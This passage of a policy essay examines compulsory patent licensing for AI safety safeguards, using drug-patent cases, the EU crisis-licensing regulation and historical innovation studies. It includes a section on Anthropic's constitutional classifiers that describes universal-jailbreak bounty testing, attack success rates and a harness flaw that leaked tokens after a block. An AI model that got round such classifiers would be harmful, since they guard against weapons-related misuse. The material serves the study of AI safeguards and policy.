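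Sanofi also had not shown that the public needed its drug in particular, whereas Merck had identified patients who had no equally good treatment. Alirocumab plainly lowered cholesterol. Sanofi argued that it also reduced deaths, but that reduction was not statistically significant in its clinical studies, meaning that it could too easily have arisen by chance.

Sanofi later had more success challenging the patent. In October 2020 the European Patent Office found some of Amgen's claims invalid, and Praluent stayed available in the European countries that had approved it (Goodwin, *European Patent Office Rules in Favor of Sanofi*, 2020). An AI developer in Sanofi's position would want to contest the patent while asking for a licence, especially since the validity of many patents on AI methods is uncertain.

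### India's licence to Natco

India's first compulsory licence shows how a non-use ground can work, though the patent owner was selling its product. Bayer held the Indian patent on sorafenib, a cancer drug it sold as Nexavar. The generic manufacturer Natco applied for a licence in July 2011 and received it on 9 March 2012.

Section 84 of India's Patents Act allows a request for a compulsory licence three years after the patent is granted. The applicant can argue that the invention does not meet the public's reasonable requirements, that its price is not reasonably affordable, or that the owner has not "worked" the patent in India. The patent controller who decided the Nexavar case accepted all three arguments, according to Managing IP's *Bombay High Court upholds Nexavar compulsory licence*.

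Bayer had imported Nexavar, and the controller held that importing a drug did not amount to working the patent in India. His idea of non-use was broader than leaving an invention unused, and broader than that of German law, which counts importing as use. India's appeal board upheld the licence but questioned that part of his reasoning (Managing IP's *India’s Supreme Court declines to hear compulsory licence appeal*). Natco also won on the other two grounds, so the case does not settle whether a failure to manufacture locally would have been enough for a licence on its own.

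Bayer had charged 280,000 rupees for a month's supply of Nexavar, and Natco charged 8,800 rupees (about $160), 97% less (Intellectual Property Watch, *India's First Compulsory Licence Upheld, But Legal Fights Likely To Continue* (2013)). The controller set Bayer's royalty at 6% of Natco's net sales, and the appeal board raised it to 7% in March 2013 (Babu, *IPAB upholds Natco's compulsory license on Nexavar*). At Natco's price, 7% is 616 rupees for a month's supply, or about 0.2% of Bayer's price. The Bombay High Court (2014) upheld the licence against Bayer's challenge, and India's Supreme Court declined to take the case.

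Natco could make sorafenib without Bayer's help, so it needed only permission. The local manufacturing argument would be awkward to apply to AI, because a company that serves Indian customers from a model in an American data centre makes nothing in India, yet those customers benefit from any safeguard the model contains.

### What starts an EU crisis licence

A national licence covers only one country, and companies generally can't sell what they make under it elsewhere in the EU. After the COVID-19 pandemic, the Commission wanted a single licence covering every member state. The result was *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645*, which the EU adopted on 16 December 2025 and published on 30 December. It entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU Regulation on Compulsory Licenses in Crisis or Emergency Situations*.

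The Commission can grant a licence only after the EU has formally declared an emergency under one of the laws in the regulation's annex. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the compromise text from June 2025, listed three kinds of emergency, and the final regulation refers to the same three laws:

| Emergency | Who declares it | Who advises the Commission on a licence |
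|---|---|---|
| Internal market emergency | The Council, which represents national governments | Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board |
| Public health emergency | The Commission | Health Security Committee |
| Emergency measures for medical supplies | The Council | Health Crisis Board |

The other conditions are also strict. The Commission must conclude that using the invention is necessary to supply a "crisis-relevant product", meaning one that is indispensable for responding to the crisis or dealing with its effects. It must also conclude that voluntary agreements and other methods would not secure the product in a reasonable time. The owner must have had a chance to comment. The Commission can depart from the advisory body's opinion if it explains why.

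The licence goes only to a company that can use the invention quickly. It is non-exclusive, applies only in the EU, and expires automatically when the emergency ends.

The Commission can license an invention while the patent application is still pending, provided the application has been published, which usually happens 18 months after filing. This would suit a fast-moving field, because a new safeguard might become available years before the patent office decides whether to grant a patent. If the office refuses the patent, the owner has to refund the payments.

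### Payment and trade secrets under the regulation

The regulation does not prescribe a percentage for the payment, and the Commission sets the amount case by case. It starts from the licence's economic value, including the revenue the licensee expects and the sum that a reasonable owner and licensee would have agreed. It then considers how much public money supported the invention and how much of its research costs the owner has already recovered. It may also consider humanitarian reasons.

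Suppose a rival expects €10 million in revenue from a licensed safeguard during a six-month emergency, and the two sides would normally have agreed on a 5% royalty. The starting point would be €500,000. The Commission might set a lower amount if a public grant had paid for half the research, or a higher one if the owner had only just finished developing the method and had earned nothing from it.

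Article 2 of the final text imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets, and a recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, extends this to undisclosed know-how. Legislators strengthened these protections during negotiations in the spring of 2025. *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill* (Preiss, 2025) described the outcome as a win for drug companies such as Pfizer and Moderna. Unlike European competition law, which could force Microsoft to disclose secret specifications, the crisis regulation could not compel such disclosure.

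The French lawyer Milchior (2026) asks whether a licensee could rely on Article 13 to obtain know-how when a patent is useless without it. That article forbids the owner to do anything that could undermine the licensing process. Milchior sees a possible gap because recitals are not binding and Article 2 mentions trade secrets but not know-how.

The argument would probably fail for most AI safeguards. The EU's trade secrets directive covers undisclosed, commercially valuable know-how, so the details a rival most needs would generally count as trade secrets. The crisis regulation lets the Commission fine a licensee up to €300,000 for breaking the rules, but it provides no fine for an owner that refuses to cooperate.

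### Patent lawyers' views on cybersecurity and defence

The EU is unusual in having a compulsory licence that applies across borders, and specialists disagree about which emergencies would justify one. AIPPI, an international association of patent practitioners and owners, surveyed its national groups on compulsory licensing in 2025 and received 38 reports, which Flythström and Jha (2025) summarised in *Summary Report on “Compulsory Licensing” (SQ293)*.

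Most groups accepted cybersecurity, national defence and the security of national infrastructure as interests that could justify an ordinary compulsory licence. They were split on whether licences covering several countries should exist. If such licences did exist, a majority would allow them for public health, environmental events and infrastructure security, but the groups were divided on cybersecurity and defence.

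These categories may be hard to separate. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down power stations in three countries is both a cybersecurity problem and a threat to national infrastructure, so lawyers who oppose a cross-border licence for cybersecurity might accept one to protect infrastructure.

Most groups also thought that an owner should not have to give a compulsory licensee trade secrets or other know-how. The survey has no legal force, and its respondents work with patents, many of them for companies that own them. But it suggests that a proposal to compel the transfer of AI safety know-how would meet resistance even from lawyers who support compelled licences for cybersecurity.

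### A serious AI incident under German law

Imagine that criminals use an AI model to disable hospital computers in several EU countries. One developer has a patented training method that makes models much less likely to help with such attacks, and it refuses to license the method to a rival.

The rival could apply in Germany without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency. The raltegravir decision would help its case, because hospital patients may face an extreme risk even if few of them are in danger at any one time. Before applying, the rival should ask the patent owner for a licence early, make a serious offer and answer any counteroffer, as the alirocumab decision shows.

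The rival would then need good evidence that the method works. If a model without it gives dangerous help in 10 of 500 test requests and a model with it does so in 5 of 500, the difference could easily be chance. A difference between 100 and 50 in 5,000 requests is very unlikely to be. Developers can run thousands of tests far more cheaply than drug companies can follow thousands of patients. However, fewer dangerous answers in a test do not prove that attacks on hospitals will fall, since criminals may use another model.

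A court would also ask what else could protect the hospitals. Merck's strongest point was that some patients had no good substitute for a drug they were already taking. A rival that had built the method into its model before the owner sued could argue similarly that an injunction would remove existing protection, but one that had never used the method would be asking for permission to create a new product, which might not be ready for months.

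Even if the rival succeeded, the licence would cover only Germany.

### The same incident under the EU regulation

The hospital attack would have trouble meeting the EU regulation's first condition. The public health law in its annex covers threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin, not computer failures. The attack could more plausibly count as an internal market emergency, but only if it disrupted the movement of goods, services or people, or the supply of essential products, enough to persuade the Council to act. An attack that closed several major ports might qualify, but one that stole patients' records from a single hospital group would not.

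A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would clearly count as a public health emergency, but the indispensable products would be vaccines, tests and protective equipment. Although a filter that stops models from explaining how to grow a virus might prevent a second attack, the Commission would have to stretch the definition to call it indispensable for dealing with the first.

Software also fits the regulation badly. The definition of a crisis-relevant product does not exclude software, and the licence can cover a process needed to make such a product, which might include a training method. But most people use AI models over the internet, which looks more like buying a service, and the regulation provides licences only for products, even though its description of emergencies includes shortages of services.

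Its detailed rules assume physical goods:

| Rule | Difficulty for an AI model |
|---|---|
| The licence sets a maximum quantity | One copy of a model can serve millions of people |
| Special packaging, colour or shape should distinguish licensed products, where feasible | A model that people use online has none of these |
| Labels must say that the product is not for export | Customers outside the EU may use the same model |
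| Customs officers stop exports | Nothing physical crosses the border |

The Commission could adapt some of these rules, for example by counting users instead of copies. The ban on exports would be a bigger problem, because a developer might have to remove the licensed safeguard for users outside the EU. Anthropic found that it had no reliable way to limit even a text watermark by region.

The regulation also does not cover copyright or database rights, so a licensee would have to write its own code and could not demand the owner's labelled examples of dangerous requests. The regulation applies only to what inventors can patent. The European Patent Office does not grant patents on computer programs or mathematical methods as such, though it accepts software that serves a technical purpose. It regards sorting text by its content alone as a linguistic purpose, not a technical one, so a simple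 filter for dangerous prompts might not be patentable. Rivals could then build their own version without a licence.

Safety features on chips may also fall outside the regulation. A crisis licence cannot cover products that the relevant emergency law excludes, and the Commission's 2022 proposal for the internal market emergency law excluded semiconductors, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*.

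Timing may be the hardest problem to fix. A drug can treat people after an epidemic begins, but an AI safeguard is most useful before an incident. Under the regulation, a rival could obtain a licence only after the EU declared an emergency, and would then need time to retrain its model. When the emergency ended, the rival would have to remove the safeguard or negotiate with an owner that knew how expensive removal would be. The Commission must review the list of emergencies by the end of 2027 and could propose adding a law on cyberattacks, but a licence would still be available only during a declared emergency.

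## What compelled licences did to innovation after 1917 and 1956

The main objection to compelled licences is that they could reduce future innovation. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from the results. If it expects a government to make it share them cheaply, it may do less research or keep more of its findings secret. When Brazil licensed Merck's HIV drug efavirenz in 2007, Merck called this an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Forcing developers to share their current AI safeguards could similarly reduce the number of new safeguards available to share later.

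Economic theory also offers reasons to expect compelled licences to increase innovation. Inventors build on one another's work, so a patent that rewards one invention can block the next. A patent owner that faces new competitors may also invent more to stay ahead of them.

Economists have tested these ideas on two large episodes, the American seizure of German patents in the First World War and the 1956 order that opened the Bell telephone company's patents. In both cases, the inventors had finished their work before learning that others would be allowed to use it, so the studies are much better evidence of what happens after a licence than of how companies act when they expect one.

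### German chemical patents in American hands

Before the war, German companies dominated the chemistry of dyes and drugs. They received about 70% of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American companies use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress extended the act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents.

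The Chemical Foundation then licensed the chemical patents to American companies, mostly between 1919 and 1922. The licences were non-exclusive and cost less than the market rate, and the foundation collected the royalties. The German owners lost their American patents altogether, which is harsher than an ordinary compelled licence.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measured how the licences compelled after 1917 affected American inventors. It used nearly 130,000 US patents from 1875 to 1939 in 19 classes of chemistry, which the Patent Office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American companies had taken licences in 336 of these. The paper compared the change in patenting by Americans in those subclasses with the change in the others. If patents rose by five a year in the first group and three in the second, for example, it would attribute the difference of two to the licences.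 This method removes the effect of anything that helped all of chemistry equally, such as better scientific education.

They found an increase of roughly 20%, but the estimate varies with the subclasses they include:

| Subclasses compared | Extra American patents per subclass each year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.151 | 24% |
| Only those that already existed | 0.142 | 16% |
| Only those that were the main subclass of a patent | 0.024 | 8%, not statistically significant |

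The last row matters because the Patent Office lists many patents under several subclasses, so the full sample counts some inventions more than once. But American patenting rose significantly with the number of licences in a subclass even in the smallest sample, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

American companies also chose which patents to license, so the study would overstate the licences' effect if companies had picked fields that were about to grow anyway. The evidence suggests that they instead sought licences where American chemistry was weak, which would tend to make the study understate the effect. Americans had produced 85% of the earlier inventions across all the subclasses with confiscated patents, but only 50% in the subclasses where companies took licences.

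Moser and Voena still found an increase when they used the number of patents available in each subclass instead of the number that companies chose. As a further check, they looked at French inventors, who could not get these licences but would have gained just as much from the wartime absence of German competitors. French patenting in the licensed subclasses did not change measurably.

### The time American companies needed to learn

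The increase in American patents first became statistically significant in 1927, and the full effect began in 1931. Since the Patent Office took about three years to grant a patent, companies were filing the additional applications by the late 1920s, six to nine years after most of the licences.

Much of the delay came from missing know-how. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired production machinery as well as patents from the German company Bayer, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia described the temperatures and pressures in detail but left out the catalysts, and American companies took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

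Companies seem to have filled some of these gaps through practice. Each licence that Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 extra Du Pont patents a year in that subclass, compared with 0.014 for each licence held by another company. This difference would be expected if companies learn an invention by making it, though Moser and Voena acknowledge that Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it had already planned.

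A rival AI developer would probably learn faster than Du Pont did. Du Pont was trying to build in months expertise that German companies had acquired over decades, whereas the leading AI developers have similar skills and hire from one another. But the rival would still lack whatever the patent left out, such as the training data for a safeguard, just as BASF's patents left out the catalysts.

### Invention in Germany after the seizures

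American companies gained from the licences, but the objection to compelled licensing concerns the inventors who lost exclusive rights. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) examined 79,591 chemical patents applied for in Germany between 1900 and 1930 and divided them into 212 research fields. American companies had licensed at least one German invention in 101 of these fields.

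| Average German applications per field each year | 1900–1918 | 1919–1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patents, fields with licences | 10.77 | 16.49 | +53% |
| All patents, fields without licences | 5.05 | 5.54 | +10% |
| Longer-lasting patents, fields with licences | 6.28 | 8.05 | +28% |
| Longer-lasting patents, fields without licences | 2.56 | 2.28 | −11% |

Some of the difference reflects changes that affected inventors everywhere, such as scientific breakthroughs. Baten and his colleagues adjusted for these changes using patents by foreign inventors. After the adjustment, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in fields with licences, an increase of 28%.

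More patents don't necessarily mean more useful inventions, since a company can file minor ones to obstruct competitors. German patent owners had to pay renewal fees that rose every year, which gave them a reason to drop patents of little value. The "longer-lasting" patents in the table are those that owners renewed for at least five years. For these, the adjusted increase was 17%, so some of the extra patents were probably filed to obstruct competitors, but not all.

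The companies whose patents Americans had licensed also invented more. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) put the increase at 30%. The 2015 version, before publication, had estimated 91%, or 35% excluding the years after 1924, when the largest German chemical companies were combining into IG Farben. Because the estimates vary so much, the study is good evidence that these companies' patenting did not collapse, but weak evidence of how much it grew.

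Competition is a plausible explanation for the increase in patenting. In fields with licences, the average number of active German firms with no licensed patents of their own rose from 2.29 to 3.90, while in other fields it rose only from 1.22 to 1.50. The increase in patenting was also concentrated in fields that a few firms had dominated. Established companies in those fields faced new rivals in Germany and America.

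Azo dyes, a large family of synthetic colours, were an exception to this pattern. American companies licensed more patents there than in any other field, yet German patent applications fell from about 29 a year to 24. Baten and colleagues blame the collapse of wartime demand, which left German dye factories with too much capacity.

The episode is limited evidence on the objection because the German companies lost their American patents but could still get German ones, so they kept exclusive rights in their home market. An AI developer that had to license a safeguard in its main market would lose more.

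The other limitation is that comparing fields with and without licences does not detect effects common to both. The United States confiscated all German-owned American patents, whether or not anyone licensed them, so more than half of the fields without licences also contained confiscated patents. If the seizures had made German companies more cautious about research in general, for example because they feared future confiscation, patenting would have suffered in both groups of fields.

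### The Bell System's patents after 1956

AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone service. It included the local and long-distance operating companies, the manufacturer Western Electric, and the research laboratory Bell Labs. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing that Bell shut out other equipment makers, partly by refusing to license patents. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national security and lobbied against a break-up.

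The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree that left Bell intact. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and its later patents too, though it could charge reasonable royalties for those. It also could not enter any industry except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents.

A federal investigation in 1934 reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. Bell Labs did basic research in many sciences, including work that led to the transistor and the solar cell, and much of it had no direct use in a telephone network. The unused inventions were therefore not necessarily suppressed in the way that worried Justice Douglas.

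Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether free access led other companies to build on this work. Patents cite related earlier patents, so the researchers counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's and compared this with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%. That was about 1,000 extra citations in total, or roughly one for every eight patents.

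Small and young companies accounted for most of the increase. Follow-on work by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, established companies. Large companies could often trade their own patents for access to Bell's, whereas start-ups had little to offer in return. A compelled licence for an AI safeguard might likewise help a small developer more than a large one.

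The 1956 decree failed in telecommunications, the market that had prompted the lawsuit. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting increase in innovation only in other fields. Competitors could now use Bell's telecommunications patents, about 42% of its total, without paying. But they still had few customers, because Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies. A free licence for an AI safeguard would similarly achieve little if the safeguard's owner also controlled the only platform on which rivals could sell their models.

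The benefits outside telecommunications may not all have come from the licences. The decree also kept Bell out of those industries, so a start-up that built on a Bell patent knew Bell would not compete with it. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore considered the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. He connected Bell's liberal licensing with the scientists who left Bell Labs to work on semiconductors elsewhere, including William Shockley, who set up his company in Palo Alto. These scientists took know-how with them, so patent licences alone might have had less effect.

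Bell did less follow-on work on its old patents after 1956, but other companies' increase outweighed this. Bell had unusual reasons to keep investing. As a regulated monopoly, it could earn an approved rate of return whether or not it had exclusive rights to its inventions. It also did not sell products in the new industries that used its patents, so it lost no customers as they grew. Watzinger and colleagues regard this as a strength of their study, because it isolates the effect of competition on innovation. But it also makes the Bell case a weak test of the objection that compelled licences discourage the owner from investing.

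Research on other ways of removing patent protection shows that the benefit of access varies. Watzinger and colleagues compare their 17% with an earlier study that found a 50% increase in follow-on work after courts invalidated patents, and with a study of human gene patents that found no effect. People mostly go to court over important patents, which may explain the higher figure. Compelled licensing of a safeguard might have a large effect if many developers want to build on it, but would not if they can easily replace it.

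### Evidence on research budgets and secrecy

Research spending is more direct evidence about incentives than patent counts, which can mislead when companies react to a licence by changing what they patent. In *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), the economist F. M. Scherer compared companies that antitrust decrees had forced to license patents with companies under no such order. He found no sign that the companies forced to license spent less on research relative to sales. But companies attracted these decrees partly because they were large and held important patents, so they might have had bigger research budgets than the others anyway.

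Scherer also worked on a 1959 study, which found that companies under such decrees tended to patent less. Together, the two results suggest that some companies continued their research but kept more of it secret. For safety techniques, this could be worse than a modest fall in research, because competitors would lose both the published description and the chance of a licence.

In *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation?* (2003), the law professor Colleen Chien looked at six compelled licences issued on drug patents in the 1980s and 1990s. She compared the companies' patenting and other research activity before and after each licence and found no uniform decline. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Chien argued that the harm depends on whether a company could predict the licence when it decided to invest and how important the affected market was to it.

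A 2022 study in the Review of Economics and Statistics tested expectations more directly. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, it followed drugs whose patents were invalidated during development. Their developers still had data exclusivity, which temporarily stops competitors from using the developer's clinical trials to get their own versions approved, but this could end sooner than the patent would have. The study measured how losing a year of expected exclusivity affected a drug's chance of reaching the market. The effect came mainly from patents invalidated early in development and from the decisions of large companies.

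This supports part of the objection. Early in development, a drug company hasn't yet paid for most of its trials and can still abandon the project. An AI developer may need much less money to finish a safeguard, so the effect could be very different in size. The owners of the invalidated patents also received no royalties from them, whereas the owner of a compulsorily licensed patent normally receives some payment.

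### The National Institutes of Health pricing clause

Between 1989 and 1995, the NIH tried a standing condition for companies that developed drugs with its scientists and wanted exclusive licences to the results. They had to accept that a drug's price should bear a reasonable relationship to the public money spent on it and to the public's health needs. Companies knew about this condition before they invested.

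Drug companies objected, and in April 1995 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause. He said it had driven industry away from collaborations that could have benefited the public. The number of new agreements then rose, and opponents of price conditions have cited this as evidence that the clause did harm.

A later comparison weakened that argument by showing that the NIH had signed similar numbers of agreements before 1989, without the clause. If the clause had scared many companies away, the numbers should have fallen when it was introduced. The later rise might have had other causes, such as growth in the biotechnology industry.

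The counts don't show whether the clause discouraged the most promising projects or changed how much companies invested in each one. The clause was also a condition on price, and a company that disliked it could decline to work with the NIH. A law that compelled licences for privately funded AI safeguards would be harder to avoid, unless developers turned to secrecy.

### One-off orders and standing rules

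These studies are fairly good evidence that a one-off licence on existing patents can increase invention by the companies that receive it, and that the owners do not necessarily cut back on their own inventing. The effect of a permanent rule that companies can anticipate is much less certain. None of the studies measured whether people became safer, which cannot be inferred from an increase in patents on dyes or transistors.

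Baten and colleagues warn against applying their results to repeated licensing. They argue that before an invention exists, a government wants to promise its inventor exclusive rights, because the promise encourages research. Once the invention exists, the government gains more by letting everyone use it. Companies that see governments break this promise several times will stop believing it. They conclude that compelled licences can promote innovation if governments can credibly limit them to exceptional emergencies.

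That condition is hard to meet in AI because safety techniques may go out of date quickly. A German chemical patent from 1915 was still useful to an American company in the 1920s. But if developers replaced their safeguards every two years and each licensing case took one year, an order would give rivals only one useful year. The government would need about five orders to supply rivals for a decade. After the first two or three, every developer would expect the next, so the exceptional measure would in practice have become a standing rule.

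The alternative is to openly adopt a standing rule with predictable limits. A statute could specify which safety techniques it covers, how serious the danger must be and how an agency will calculate the royalty. Developers could then plan for a partial loss of exclusivity instead of guessing whether they would lose it entirely. This might discourage less research than a vague power that could reach any invention. But it would discourage some if the royalty were too low, and neither the German nor the Bell study provides a way to estimate how much.

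Secrecy would probably be a bigger problem in AI than it was in chemistry. Patents protect chemical products exceptionally well, which gave German companies a strong reason to keep applying for them after 1918. AI developers can more easily keep a training method secret and so avoid a rule that covers only patents. A government that introduced such a rule would need to track safety research budgets and publications as well as patents, because a fall in patents could mean either that developers had stopped inventing safeguards or that they had stopped disclosing them.

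## A compelled licence for an AI safeguard, worked through

Some AI safeguards are only partly public, so a licensing rule would have to deal with the part a developer withholds. A well-documented example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that check what people ask Claude, the company's language model, and what it answers. They block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published the method and its test results, but not everything a rival would need to reproduce them. It had no duty to publish any of this.

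### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model without safety training to write harmless and harmful requests and answers based on these rules. They varied the examples by translating and rewording them and by including known tricks for getting past safeguards. They then trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second rescores the answer after every token, so it can cut the answer off partway through.

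Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. The company estimates that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the safeguard. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a way to make the model answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

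A later version was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Human testers had not attacked this version, so the 3,000 hours of testing and the low refusal rate apply to different systems.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost further. Their system checks all traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. They compared four designs:

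| Design | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

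A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight questions. Testers found one such vulnerability in the final design, after about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four. Even if the new design were no harder to break, they would have found one or none roughly one time in nine, so the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 0.38% rate from 2025 suggests, because the older design in this table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

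### What Anthropic has published and what a rival would lack

The two papers give the rules on chemical weapons, the steps for generating examples and the formulas for training the classifiers and the probe. Anthropic has not released the training examples or the classifiers' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details "to preserve system security". Engineers at another laboratory could build something similar from the papers, but they would have to generate examples, find attacks and choose settings themselves.

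Small mistakes in that work can matter. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak in the early version, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer as harmful. The surrounding software had then kept sending up to 128 tokens after the flag.

A rival would also have to check for patents, because publishing a method does not give anyone permission to use it. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and patent offices usually keep applications confidential for 18 months. If Anthropic had applied in January 2026 for a patent on the method in its January 2025 paper, the application might not have become public until July 2027, so a search in 2026 could not rule one out.

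### A draft licence

No existing American law would force Anthropic to supply this material to a competitor. The following terms show what a new one might require:

| Part of the licence | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency finds that the safeguard greatly reduces a specified danger, that rivals have no adequate substitute, and that the owner has refused reasonable terms |
| Applicant | A developer whose model poses the same danger and that promises to install the safeguard within 90 days |
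| Handover | The full rules, training examples, settings and test results, 20 days of engineers' help, and permission under any patents, but no model weights |
| Payment | A royalty agreed by the two companies or, after 60 days, set by an arbitrator |
| Confidentiality | Access for named staff only, with criminal penalties for leaks |
| Oversight | Independent tests of the material and of the applicant's finished service |

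Constitutional classifiers would probably not meet the trigger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI already has its own two-stage system, whose first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology. A rival that can build or copy something comparable does not need a compelled licence. Also, most of the evidence that Anthropic's system works comes from Anthropic, although British and American government institutes have tested versions of it.

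An agency might also act too late. If it had granted a licence 18 months after the 2025 paper, rivals would have received the older design in July 2026, six months after Anthropic published one that needed much less computing power. The licence could cover later improvements, but the owner would then have to share each one as it made it. Microsoft complained about having to do this under its own order in Europe.

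The rule on applicants limits the licence to companies that want the safeguard. Those that consider it a nuisance will not apply, even if their models are the most dangerous. An agency would also have to decide whether foreign companies could apply. American pesticide law, which makes companies share safety data in return for payment, is a partial precedent. The EPA may not disclose such data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted it agrees (*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, US Supreme Court, 1984). A similar rule for AI would ease fears about national security, but attackers could still use foreign models that lacked the safeguard.

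A more serious problem with the handover is that the training examples, which rivals need most, include harmful answers written by a model without safety training. Handing over these examples to four competitors would create four more copies of the kind of information the classifiers are supposed to block. An agency could leave out the harmful answers, but the rest would be much less useful.

The draft excludes weights because the separate classifier is a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic sells. Anthropic could instead run the classifier as a service for its rivals, but they would have to send Anthropic their customers' conversations. The service would also give them only half of the 2026 system. The other half is a probe that reads Claude's internal numbers, so a rival would need to train a new probe on its own model.

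The draft's payment rules follow the pesticide law. Under that law, if the companies cannot agree on payment, either can start binding arbitration, and an owner that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment. But an arbitrator pricing an AI safeguard would have no market price to go by, and much of the benefit of preventing an attack would not appear in either company's revenue.

Each additional licence makes a leak more likely. If each company that holds the examples has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one of five companies does so is almost 10%. Criminal penalties might reduce that risk, but engineers who change jobs will still know what they learned.

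Oversight has to cover the finished service because a company could install the classifier and set it to block almost nothing. The company would avoid annoying customers and could still claim to have the safeguard. The licence should require a minimum level of protection, and the testers would need enough access to measure it and clear legal powers, which the trustee in the Microsoft case lacked.

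### How high the royalty must be

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 to develop, in millions of dollars. It is worth 8 to its maker in use and another 5 if no rival has it. Without a licensing law, the maker expects to gain 13 for its 10 and goes ahead. Under a compelled licence it loses the 5 but receives royalties from four rivals:

| Royalty from each rival | Value in use plus royalties | Gain or loss after development costs |
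|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3 |

The royalty must be at least 0.5 for the maker to recover its costs. At a royalty of 1, the maker would still develop the safeguard even if it knew it would be compelled to license it. But it would not license voluntarily at that price, because four royalties bring in 4 and exclusivity is worth 5. At a royalty between 0.5 and 1.25, a compelled licence spreads the safeguard without stopping its development.

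The example assumes the project is certain to succeed. With an 80% chance of success, the expected value with exclusivity is 80% of 13, or 10.4, so the maker still goes ahead. With a royalty of 1, the expected value is 80% of 12, or 9.6, so the maker doesn't go ahead. The royalty would have to be at least 1.125, which leaves an arbitrator very little room for error. The minimum also rises if fewer rivals apply. If only two of the four apply, each must pay at least 1 even when success is certain.

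The calculation leaves out several other possibilities. The maker might have a more profitable use for the money even if the safeguard would pay for itself. It might keep the method's existence secret, so that nobody knows to request a licence. A company might also wait for a rival to develop the safeguard and then apply for a licence. However, some developers would build safeguards at a loss because they care about the danger or fear the consequences of an accident. Studies of past compelled licences do not provide realistic values for any of these numbers.

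### Trade secrets as constitutional property

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The pesticide maker in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the EPA to register its products. The law let the agency rely on this data when it considered a competitor's application and disclose some of it publicly. The Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets protected by state law can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

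Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the government promised by law to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted then could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data submitted before 1972, because the government had not yet made that promise. It also had no claim over data submitted after the 1978 change, because companies could see from the law how the EPA could use their data and decide whether registration was worth it.

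The Court did not stop the programme, even for the data submitted between 1972 and 1978. Monsanto first had to seek payment through arbitration and could then sue the federal government if it received too little. The Court also accepted that avoiding duplicated research was a public purpose, although competitors gained most directly.

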